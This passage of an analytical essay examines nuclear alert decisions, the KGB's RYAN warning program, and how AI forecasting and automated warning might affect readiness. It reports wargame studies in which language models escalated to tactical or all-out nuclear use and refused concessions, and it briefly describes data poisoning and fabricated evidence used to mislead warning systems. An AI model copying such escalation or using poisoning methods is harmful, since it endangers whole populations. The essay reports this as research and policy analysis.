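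Better data may not settle the question. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (2025) coded more than 400 statements and actions from autumn 2021 to January 2025. A count like this can show when the signals came, but researchers can't tell whether they worked without knowing what other governments would have done in their absence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers assessments of nuclear signals too subjective to code readily. It warns that treating every gesture as a threat can weaken a country's resolve, while dismissing them all as bluffs could be disastrous.

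### What happened after past alerts

The table compares five alerts from earlier sections with one from April 1978 that Bracken describes. Two Soviet missile submarines had moved unusually close to the American east coast. SAC raised the alert level at several bases and dispersed bombers to show Moscow that the United States had noticed, and the submarines soon moved back.

| Alert | Did the other side raise its readiness in response? | Was it hard to stand down? | Did the signal work? |
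|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1962 | Yes, but not as far | SAC stayed at DEFCON 2 for over three weeks after the settlement | Perhaps, alongside the blockade, the invasion threat and the trade over Turkey |
| United States, 1969 | No general Soviet alert | No, the plan had an end date | No, if the aim was help with Vietnam |
| United States, 1973 | No, Brezhnev refused to mobilize | Kissinger delayed it for the sake of appearances | Unclear, since Moscow probably did not plan to intervene |
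| United States, 1978 | No, the submarines moved away | Not known | Apparently |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | No, Perroots advised against it | Not known | Probably a precaution rather than a signal |
| Russia, 2022 | None known | Not known | Unclear, since NATO stayed out of the fighting but kept helping Ukraine |

These cases show little sign of the ratchet that Bracken feared. The Soviet Union clearly responded to an American alert only in 1962, and its response fell well short of matching that alert. The evidence is better that alerts can outlast the worst of the danger, as in 1962, but even that long alert did not force American officials to take a further step.

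The table doesn't directly support the claim that alerts give a president more time to decide, either. None of these crises ended in a nuclear attack, so no president had to rely on the dispersed bombers while deciding how to respond to one. The 1978 alert is the best example of a successful signal. It was small, it responded to a specific Soviet move, and Moscow could reverse that move without a public retreat. But the submarines might have been due to leave anyway, so the timing could be a coincidence.

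Six alerts without a war are also weak evidence that alerts are safe. If each had carried a one in ten chance of ending in nuclear war, there would still have been about a 53 percent chance of getting through all six. The reactions stopped because Brezhnev in 1973 and Perroots in 1983 decided not to answer an alert with another. Both made that choice before the two sides had dispersed most of their bombers and submarines, and no case shows whether leaders would be as patient afterwards.

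## How well do computers perform at strategic warning?

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began using a computer model to warn of an American nuclear attack. Computers have since become very good at finding aircraft in satellite images, and the best AI forecasters now roughly match the best human forecasters on ordinary political questions. But nobody can measure how well a computer would predict a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed country, because no such attack has ever happened.

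### The KGB's score for Soviet power

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the report of an investigation by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that followed Perroots's memorandum, contains the fullest account of the KGB's model. The National Security Archive took 12 years to get the report released, and censors removed parts of the passages about the model.

The model used 40,000 weighted pieces of data on the military, economic and political factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date, and the state planning agency supplied secret economic figures. The KGB fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe with a score of 60, though they preferred 70. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that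 they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

The KGB thought this score would provide strategic warning because it assumed that the United States might attack once it was decisively stronger than the Soviet Union. There was already good evidence against that assumption, since Kennedy chose a blockade in 1962 even though the United States had far more nuclear weapons. The Soviet economy was in trouble, and a falling score could reflect that without indicating anything about what Ronald Reagan intended to do.

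The Politburo reportedly received the model's results every month. The board's report includes an allegation that the Soviet Union would have attacked first within weeks of the score dropping below 40, but censors have removed the source. The board found no evidence that the model was tied to military plans or that the Politburo made contingency plans based on it. It called the model's influence on the Politburo "not clear", though it suspected that a numerical score would appeal to leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers.

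### Watching the White House parking lot

The KGB's other early-warning effort relied on spies. In May 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, made looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack a top priority for officers abroad. This program is usually called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The American board used almost the same name, VRYAN, for both the program and the computer model.

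The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) shows what the officers were looking for. Some of the signs would have impressed Cynthia Grabo, such as crews loading nuclear weapons onto bombers that were not normally on alert, or missile submarines leaving port in a hurry. Others were much weaker, such as a full parking lot at the White House, officials leaving dinners early and former presidents arriving in Washington. Under separate instructions, officers also had to track movements of gold, jewelry and rare paintings.

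Most of these things happen for innocent reasons, and some of the indicators would appear almost whatever the West did. *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986), by East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, proposed additions to the list. Western troops entering East Berlin much more often would count as a sign of tension, and so would their ceasing to enter at all. Another sign was an effort by Western intelligence services to keep to their usual routine when other events suggested they should be busier, so even normal behavior might not be reassuring.

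The reporting rules made this worse. From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing new. According to the board, none of the political officers working on RYAN in London believed an attack was imminent. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and thought their own station was partly to blame because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy the demand. Reports that found nothing new could have been useful, since the absence of an indicator is also evidence.

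Schaefer, Jones and Fischer recount in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that the KGB officer Oleg Gordievsky described a "vicious circle" in which Moscow asked for alarming information, became alarmed when it arrived and asked for more. If officers would send an alarming report regardless of what they saw, that report should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger.

*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records a warning from a KGB general, Lev Shapkin, that the long list of indicators could be misleading. About a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always ready, so an attack would not necessarily set off every indicator. Shapkin wanted to keep only the indicators that an attacker could not avoid setting off. The KGB also decided to give its officers abroad tasks based on the list instead of the list itself, partly to avoid boilerplate.

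Two years later the catalogue still had 292 indicators. The Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of them to some extent, but it had no reliable way to monitor American strategic nuclear forces. It was still trying to work out which indicators mattered most.

It also listed a plan for using computers as a future task. Schaefer and colleagues found no sign that either service had given the indicators numerical weights, and the files do not show whether any number of them would have triggered a warning. The surviving documents do not describe a Soviet computer that predicted war by adding up indicators such as parked cars. The model that compared national power did use weights and a threshold.

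RYAN changed how Soviet spies behaved. When Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, officers in at least two Soviet missions abroad went on alert and watched American installations until the funeral. The CIA's *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations* argues that Soviet leaders wanted RYAN's warnings mainly so that they could strike first. RYAN's effect on the Soviet alert during Able Archer 83 is unknown, because historians have not found the RYAN report for the month of the exercise. Much of the program was built up after the exercise. The KGB created a special division for it only in July 1984, and the East Germans began systematic collection in 1985.

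The monthly reports continued until at least April 1989, when the Cold War was nearly over. In one from November 1987, the KGB predicted that NATO would be less active in December because its annual exercises had finished. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, later called the whole program "window dressing".

### American crisis forecasting

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, also paid for computerized crisis forecasting, beginning in the 1970s. Its researchers counted the threats, protests and other dealings between governments that newspapers reported, and looked for unusual changes. One result was the Early Warning and Monitoring System. The method was cheap and others could check it, but newspapers rarely report preparations that a government has managed to hide, so they would have been little help in finding the Soviet missiles on their way to Cuba.

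In 2007 DARPA started a more ambitious project, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS). Software extracted events from millions of news stories, and statistical models used those events to forecast rebellions, insurgencies, ethnic or religious violence, domestic political crises and international crises in 29 countries in Asia and the Pacific. DARPA wanted the forecasts to be at least 80 percent accurate, and a team led by Lockheed Martin reported meeting that target in tests on past events.

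Eighty percent accuracy is less impressive when the event is rare. If a country has an international crisis in 2 percent of months, a model that always predicts calm is right 98 percent of the time but misses every crisis. More useful measures are how many of the real crises a model caught and how many of its alarms were false. ICEWS was a serious attempt to forecast political instability, but it did not try to predict nuclear attack.

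### What armed forces use now

Armed forces now use AI widely to find and sort evidence. The best-known American system is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to identify objects in drone video. It now combines satellite images with other intelligence and displays possible targets on a map. NATO bought a version in 2025. Intelligence agencies also intercept far more messages than people could read, and they use software to transcribe, translate and search them.

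Tools like these could help with strategic warning. A program that checks every new photograph of an air base might notice missing bombers hours before a human analyst looked at the picture. The extra hours would be valuable to a country whose own bombers need most of a day to get ready. But analysts would still have to work out why the bombers had left, and there is no public evidence that Maven estimates the chance of a nuclear attack.

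The American military has tested something closer to indications and warning. In 2021 General Glen VanHerck, then commander of NORAD, described a series of trials called the Global Information Dominance Experiments. Software looked for changes such as more cars in a parking lot or a submarine preparing to leave port, then prompted people to take a closer look with another sensor. VanHerck said this could give commanders days of warning instead of minutes or hours. The KGB had also been interested in parking lots, but the software could watch far more of them and had no incentive to please superiors. The trials showed that the software could spot changes, but it is much harder to show that such changes mean an attack is coming.

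STRATCOM's public statements are mostly about what it hopes to do with AI. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in 2024 and 2025 that AI would help the command handle large amounts of data and speed up decisions, and that people would still make them. He did not describe a working system that judges whether Russia or China is preparing to attack.

Saalman's survey for SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute, covers China, India and the United States, and draws on official documents, technical journals, and news and industry reports. The American uses it identifies are mostly in maintenance, testing, equipment diagnostics and nuclear stockpile management. Some could affect readiness, for example by helping to keep B-52s fit to fly, but they don't interpret an adversary's behavior.

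China looks more interested in using AI for warning. Saalman lists radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese systems where AI may help with decision-making and situational awareness. A November 2025 white paper also names strategic early warning among the capabilities China is building for its nuclear forces. Chinese experts disagree about the likely effect. A 2018 Tsinghua University report argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when countries distrust each other, while other Chinese experts fear that AI could intensify escalation.

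In India, Saalman found software for recognizing faces and voices and for evaluating patterns of threats, but little official discussion of nuclear uses. None of this shows that any of the three countries relies on AI to decide whether to raise its nuclear alert level. The lack of public proof is fairly weak evidence that they don't, since a government with such a system would have good reason to keep it secret.

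### AI against the best human forecasters

The public evidence on forecasting is much better. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks people and AI systems to predict future events. In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

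Some of the questions come from regularly updated data, including counts of violent events in particular countries. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on those in May. Other questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and more often require judgment about a one-off event. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these market questions. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

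The institute's superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped competing two years ago. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

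Live contests avoid this problem and produce similar results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | -11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | -8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | -17.7 |
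| Second quarter of 2025 | -20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | -1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | -0.3 |

The summer gap was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten, so it matters which AI a government uses. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with top humans on political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but his change of mind is consistent with the scores.

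Tests on past events are less trustworthy because, as *AI Forecasting in 2026* points out, information about the outcome often leaks into them. A model that seems to predict the invasion of Ukraine may be using reports written after it began.

Even good results on future events may partly reflect other people's work, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on its market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters and found none that reliably beat that price, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. This doesn't undermine the comparison between those two, but an analyst working from secret intelligence in a crisis would have no equally well-informed market to consult.

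Tournament questions also differ from the questions officials face in an alert decision. Officials need to know how likely an attack is, but they also need a conditional forecast of how the adversary would react if the bombers were loaded. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

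Establishing cause and effect is harder still, because governments tend to order alerts when a crisis is already dangerous. The institute is studying this kind of question with the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do with a real event such as the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

Good forecasters also make the same mistakes on some subjects. Alexander notes that both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it then solved one. If such failures come when events break with the past, as a nuclear attack would, a strong average score is weak evidence that forecasters would foresee an attack.

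### No cases to learn from

The last nuclear attack was in August 1945, on a country that had no nuclear weapons. By the end of November 2026, 975 months had passed without another. Suppose three forecasters had each given a constant monthly probability of a nuclear attack throughout that time. For each forecaster, the table shows how likely 975 months without an attack would have been if that probability were correct.

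| Forecast for each month | Chance of 975 months without an attack |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 18,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 38% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

The first forecaster was almost certainly too pessimistic. The record is only about 2.4 times as likely under the third forecaster's forecasts as under the second's, although their forecasts differ by a factor of ten. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, so zero is perfect and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. The second forecaster would score 0.000001 and the third 0.00000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, but neither forecaster would have given any warning, because their forecasts never changed.

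Officials need a forecast that rises before an attack and stays low otherwise. Quiet months can show how often a system raises false alarms, but not how often it would detect real preparations. A system that has run for ten years without a false alarm might be excellent, or it might be unable to detect anything. Calculating how much one indicator adds requires both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate.

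More expertise does not solve this problem. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast long-term dangers, including nuclear war, in a tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score them only on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate. That is a reason to take both groups seriously, but it doesn't test their estimates of nuclear war later in the century.

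Human analysts have no record of predicting nuclear attacks either, so the lack of cases is not a reason to prefer them. A modern language model can reason about an event without hundreds of examples of it, and may already be as good as most people at predicting a nuclear attack. But nobody could confirm this, and an official who trusted the model because of its results on elections or ceasefires would be guessing that its skill carries over.

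Developers could use substitutes for data on real nuclear attacks. Conventional surprise attacks are common enough to study, but they usually take much longer to prepare than nuclear ones would. War games and simulations can generate any number of simulated nuclear attacks, but a model trained on them would learn what their designers expect an attacker to do. RYAN had this weakness. Schaefer and colleagues note that some of its indicators, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Warsaw Pact itself would have prepared for war.

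An adversary would also try to hide its preparations, whereas the subjects of most tournament questions have no reason to hide what they are doing. If the adversary knew which signs the software was built to detect, it could avoid some of them, or produce them so often in exercises that analysts ignored them.

Detecting military movements is much easier to test than judging whether they will lead to a nuclear attack. Bombers disperse, submarines leave port and trucks visit warhead depots during ordinary exercises, so developers can measure how often and how quickly a program detects these movements. They have many examples of dispersals that turned out to be exercises or precautions, but none that ended in a nuclear attack.

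## What could automated warning change about alert decisions?

Software that spots military movements sooner could give officials more time to work out what those movements mean. It could also lead them to raise readiness earlier and on weaker evidence if they trust its output too much or let it start preparations on its own.

AI will probably influence alert decisions through ordinary intelligence work. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that AI for nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on uses such as intelligence analysis and planning. A photograph flagged by software or a report summarized by a language model could still influence a decision to raise alert levels, even if nobody thinks of either as part of the nuclear command system.

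### What better detection could do

The clearest benefit of automated warning is more time to decide. Suppose a rival starts to disperse its bombers and could attack 30 hours later. If American bombers need 17 hours to get ready, as the FB-111As did in 1973, officials have to order an alert by hour 13. They have three hours to decide if an analyst gets to the photographs at hour 10, but 12 hours if software flags the empty parking spots at hour 1.

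Software can also check every base in every new photograph, while analysts have to choose which bases to look at. If the software finds nothing unusual, that is therefore better evidence that nothing is happening. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who once ran Project Maven, notes that many experts expect better early warning and tracking to make crises more stable. But Shanahan warns that a country may doubt its mobile missiles and submarines would survive an attack if an adversary can track them. It might then disperse its forces sooner, so better coverage by one country could lead its adversary to raise alert levels more often.

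Earlier notice does not always favor restraint, either. With faster reporting during Able Archer 83, Perroots might have advised an alert.

A program could also record what is normal at each base and check every odd movement against innocent explanations, such as announced exercises, storms and runway repairs. In the earlier example, bomber dispersal had a 5 percent false-positive rate, and seeing it raised the probability of attack preparations from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.8 percent. If these checks rule out nine in ten false signs, the false-positive rate falls to 0.5 percent. Unexplained dispersal is then 180 times as likely when an attack is being prepared as when one is not, and seeing it raises the probability to about 15 percent. Raising the detection rate from 90 to 99 percent instead, with false positives still at 5 percent, would raise the probability only to 1.9 percent.

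The search must not dismiss real signs along with the false ones. If it dismissed half of the real signs, a sign that got through would indicate only about an 8 percent probability that preparations were real, and the program would miss more than half of all real preparations. In November 1983, analysts attributed a halt in Soviet flying to a weekend and a holiday, and a program with a calendar could have made the same mistake.

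### How the false alarms come back

A government would watch more than one indicator. Suppose it watches 100 for one country, each with the improved false-positive rate of 0.5 percent a month and appearing in 90 percent of real cases. The table compares several rules for sounding an alarm, all with the same starting probability of 1 in 1,000.

| Rule for sounding the alarm | False alarms in months without preparations | Probability of real preparations after an alarm |
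|---|---|---|
| The original single indicator appears | 5% | 1.8% |
| The improved single indicator appears | 0.5% | 15% |
| Any of 100 improved indicators appears | 39% | 0.25% |
| At least four of the 100 appear, and they are independent | 0.17% | 37% |
| At least four appear, but a big exercise sets off many of them in 5% of months | 5.2% | 1.9% |

An alarm that sounds whenever any sign on the list appears is less informative than the original indicator alone. Requiring four signs works very well if they are independent, but one large military exercise could set off dozens of them, which would remove most of the benefit. A government watching four rivals would get one false alarm in about 12 years without the effect of exercises, and five every two years with it.

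Checking more often has a similar effect. If a program has a 0.5 percent chance of a false alarm each day instead of each month, and each day's errors are independent of the others, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 14 percent of months.

### Shared mistakes and misleading scores

Several programs can agree because they share a flaw. If two agencies use models trained on the same pictures, both models may misidentify the same unfamiliar truck. French and American analysts disagreed about Ukraine, which at least showed that they had thought about it separately. If allies ran the same software, they could share its flaws too, so their agreement would be weaker evidence. Shanahan also worries that an error in one model could spread through connected systems, so that small mistakes at lower levels have large effects at higher ones.

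A single score makes weak evidence harder to notice, because a score of 90 percent could rest on clear photographs of crews loading bombs or on three summaries of one rumor.

The score could also depend on an error rate that no longer applies. Suppose that in a severe crisis the starting probability is 1 in 20. With a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, seeing bombers disperse raises it to about 90 percent. But if a conventional war has begun, and the rival would disperse its bombers in 45 percent of months anyway, the correct figure is under 10 percent. Software that used an error rate estimated in peacetime would therefore be most misleading in a crisis, when officials most needed it. In June 2025 SIPRI warned that recommendations from opaque software can bias decision-makers toward acting.

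### Planted and fabricated evidence

An adversary can mislead a warning system without breaking into it, for example by loading its bombers every few weeks until the system treats loaded bombers as normal. An attacker who did break in could tamper with the data a model learns from to teach it particular mistakes, a technique called data poisoning. SIPRI considers machine-learning systems especially vulnerable to such attacks on their integrity, which could cause serious errors in threat assessment.

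A country planning a surprise attack would want an automated warning program to show no sign of danger, while a terrorist group or a third country might want it to raise a false alarm. Shanahan warns that adversaries could fabricate audio or video of leaders making crisis statements, and use language models to write disinformation meant to distort the indicators used for strategic warning.

A cloned voice would make a hoax like the 2008 call to President Zardari more convincing. If someone posted a fake recording online, like the nuclear alert announcement that reportedly spread in May 2025, a program that scans social media might also count thousands of copies as thousands of reports. Counting each original source once would help. Comparing different kinds of evidence would also help, because someone who can fake a general's voice probably can't also put convoys on the road outside a warhead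 depot.

### When a score raises readiness by itself

There is no public evidence that any country lets a computer's score start a nuclear alert. But a government could get there through a rule that seemed sensible in peacetime:

1. To save time, commanders agree that bomber crews will return to base whenever the warning score passes a certain level.
2. In a crisis, a rival disperses its bombers as a precaution, and the score passes that level.
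3. Crews hurry back, and trucks begin moving weapons.
4. The rival's intelligence officers see this and report it.
5. Senior officials meet to discuss whether the rival intends to attack.

If crossing a warning threshold automatically raises readiness, then by the time leaders meet, their own forces are already at higher readiness and the rival may be reacting. In effect, the people who chose the threshold made the alert decision months earlier, when they knew nothing about the crisis.

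A rule based on aircraft readiness might well have put American forces on alert during Able Archer 83, before Perroots could consider why the Soviet aircraft were armed.

If the rival has similar software, each system could score the other side's response as a new threat. In the earlier example, this error raised an estimate from 2 to 36 percent in three steps. People make this mistake too, but more slowly, because they need time to meet. In 1973, two hours passed between Brezhnev's letter and the American alert order. Loading bombers also takes hours, which would slow the cycle, but recall messages and radio traffic can change within minutes.

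Developers could reduce the problem by giving the software a record of their own side's moves, as Grabo wanted governments to do for analysts, but secrecy would make this harder. In October 1969, even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs did not know the aim of Nixon's alert. A program without access to the secret orders would have treated any Soviet response as unprovoked.

### Do people trust the machine too much?

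Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

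People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Some knowledge of AI may therefore be riskier than none, although changing an answer was sometimes right.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9 percent. Only about half of these trials had wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about twice as high, at 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public in the adjusted estimates. The cadets were also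 almost twice as likely to change their answers when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested. Their training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't prove it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of all trials, and conclude that people distrust algorithms more often than they trust them too much. That figure looks too high, because if the advice was correct in half the trials, people would have rejected it nine times out of ten. The count probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

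Neither experiment involved an alert or a nuclear weapon. Participants could usually check the aircraft against a guide, whereas officials have no guide to an adversary's intentions. But officials would have more than ten seconds, and colleagues to argue with. The experiments also could not measure the opposite error, in which people do nothing because the machine has raised no alarm. That error could be just as serious for a country that relies on warning to get its bombers ready.

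### Crisis games with people

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) measured alert choices in a game with 580 players. They formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival. The researchers varied whether a team could hack the rival's nuclear command system and whether its own system had a similar weakness.

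In the milder of two crises, 38 of the 115 teams (33 percent) put nuclear forces on alert, and none used a nuclear weapon. In the more severe one, 79 of 97 teams (81 percent) put forces on alert, and nine used nuclear weapons. Counting only weapon use would have missed most of the nuclear decisions these players made.

In a wargame run by Schneider and colleagues, the ability to hack the rival made teams overconfident, which encouraged nuclear alerts and attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Fear about their own weakness gave teams no immediate reason to strike first, but it encouraged some to automate launches or let lower commanders order them. The game did not test AI warning, but its results suggest that leaders might be more dangerous when they are sure a new technology works than when they doubt it.

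### Crisis games with language models

Researchers have also had language models play the leaders. In an early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that most of the models they tested escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games with three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both sides forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides reached the level of nuclear signaling in 95 percent of games. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 percent of their games, depending on the model. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

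Payne counts alerts as a form of nuclear signaling, but the list of options given to the models did not include raising readiness as a separate step. The closest options were announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration and moving tactical ones forward. The models had no way to take a quiet precaution with their nuclear forces, so the 95 percent figure does not measure how often they raised alert levels.

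One of Payne's scenarios began with a strategic warning from intelligence agencies, which reported with high confidence that the opponent was preparing a massive first strike. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn of one game. Claude, playing against Gemini in the same scenario, de-escalated after identifying the possibility that both sides were mistaking defensive preparations for an attack. The models were also told in the briefing that hesitating meant annihilation, so the scenario shows little about how models would handle ambiguous intelligence.

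Deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in all games with one, although the scenarios differed in other ways. The models could also describe a danger and still forecast badly. Just before losing one game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but predicted that the opponent would only make a threat.

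*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers eight models and about 380,000 answers to single questions. In its escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 8 to 23 percent of the time. Again, they had no option to raise readiness. When researchers put the same escalation question to a model five times, all five answers matched in only 43 percent of cases. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which measured only recommendations to use weapons, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

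Other games have gone more peacefully. Rivera's and Payne's results led League and Dawson (2026) to expect that the AI players in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* would escalate. At first, the two imaginary countries got through a border crisis without war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will never hold the position it has in such studies, because using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision. That is a good reason not to treat the games as forecasts of what governments would do. But a model could affect an alert without being in charge, by writing the assessment that officials read before they meet.

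### More time to decide, or less?

SIPRI warns that military AI may give leaders less time to decide, because faster detection and response could push them to react faster too. General VanHerck, by contrast, hoped that software would give commanders days of warning instead of hours.

Either could be right, depending on what governments do with the hours that software saves. In the example of the dispersing bombers, the software gave officials 12 hours to decide instead of three. If standing orders required an alert within an hour of the warning, officials would have only one hour to decide, and crews would start loading bombs 11 hours earlier than necessary. The rival could also reduce the time available by learning to prepare an attack in 20 hours instead of 30. Officials would then have two hours to decide even with the software, and without it they would learn of the danger seven hours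 too late.

A government that wanted the extra time could use a high score as grounds for calling officials to a meeting, but not for moving any forces. The officials could then use the hours to call the rival, ask allies or wait for another photograph. Waiting would carry little risk if the warning came early but could be dangerous if it came late, so they would still need to know the last moment at which an alert would be useful. They should probably finish their discussion by then, but leave that deadline out of any question they put to a language model, given how GPT-5.2 behaved under deadlines.

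Officials could challenge a list of the original sources, with the best innocent explanation beside each, much more easily than a score, though the list would take longer to read. Analysts could write down their own estimates before seeing the software's, as participants in the aircraft experiments answered before they got advice. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning, so that leaders at least know when to ask how a machine reached its answer.

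A country can more easily wait to confirm a warning if its forces would survive an attack that came while it waited. With the same software, Pakistan would have more reason than the United States to act on the first warning, because an invasion could overrun Pakistan's short-range weapons before crews had readied them.

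## Do promises of human control cover alert decisions?

Promises of human control mostly don't cover alert decisions. Several nuclear-armed governments have promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The broadest promise also covers the information behind that decision. But none of the main promises specifically covers raising readiness, so a government could let software start an alert without breaking its promise.

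### What governments have promised

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a paper to a review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Shanahan quotes their promise of "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". They did not mention AI. The Biden administration used similar wording in its Nuclear Posture Review that October, promising to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in the process and makes the final decision.

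The three governments promised to keep people involved in "informing" decisions about nuclear "employment", the military term for use. That arguably includes producing a report that a rival is about to attack, because the report could inform a president's decision to launch. But the same report might only lead officials to load bombers, which is not a decision about employment. The promise also covers only "critical" actions, and Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that governments had not fully explained which actions those are.

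In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on a narrower statement, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It doesn't cover warning, advice or readiness. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026), who was a senior State Department official for arms control in 2020, calls this agreement "low-hanging fruit" because leaders were unlikely to give that decision to a computer anyway.

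Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons when Su and colleagues surveyed them. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in a decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". That is an opinion about today's technology, and he could change his mind.

Members of Congress introduced a bill in 2023, also about launches, to stop the government from spending money "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system". A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but calling bomber crews back to base is not a use of force.

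To spread the broader 2022 wording, the State Department put it in a draft declaration on military AI, then dropped it from the version published in 2023. According to Su and colleagues, officials from countries without nuclear weapons worried that a promise of human control would make human decisions to use the weapons seem legitimate. They might object to a promise about alerts for the same reason.

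### The United Nations votes

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded "human control and oversight" of the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons". It also urged nuclear powers to adopt policies under which those systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

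The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* gives 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, which is probably the final vote in the full Assembly. The United States and Russia both opposed the resolution. When the United States voted against a companion resolution on military AI, it objected to "creating a global governance regime", and it may have had the same concern here. Resolutions of this kind are not binding. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session.

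Whether the resolution covers alerts depends on what counts as a command system. The Pentagon's definition of NC3 covers most alert decisions. In China, according to Su and colleagues, the term refers mainly to software for technical command systems. A language model that summarizes intelligence reports for a defense ministry might fall outside both definitions. People could also control a system without controlling the decision, for example if engineers closely supervised a warning program but a standing order sent crews to their aircraft based on its score alone.

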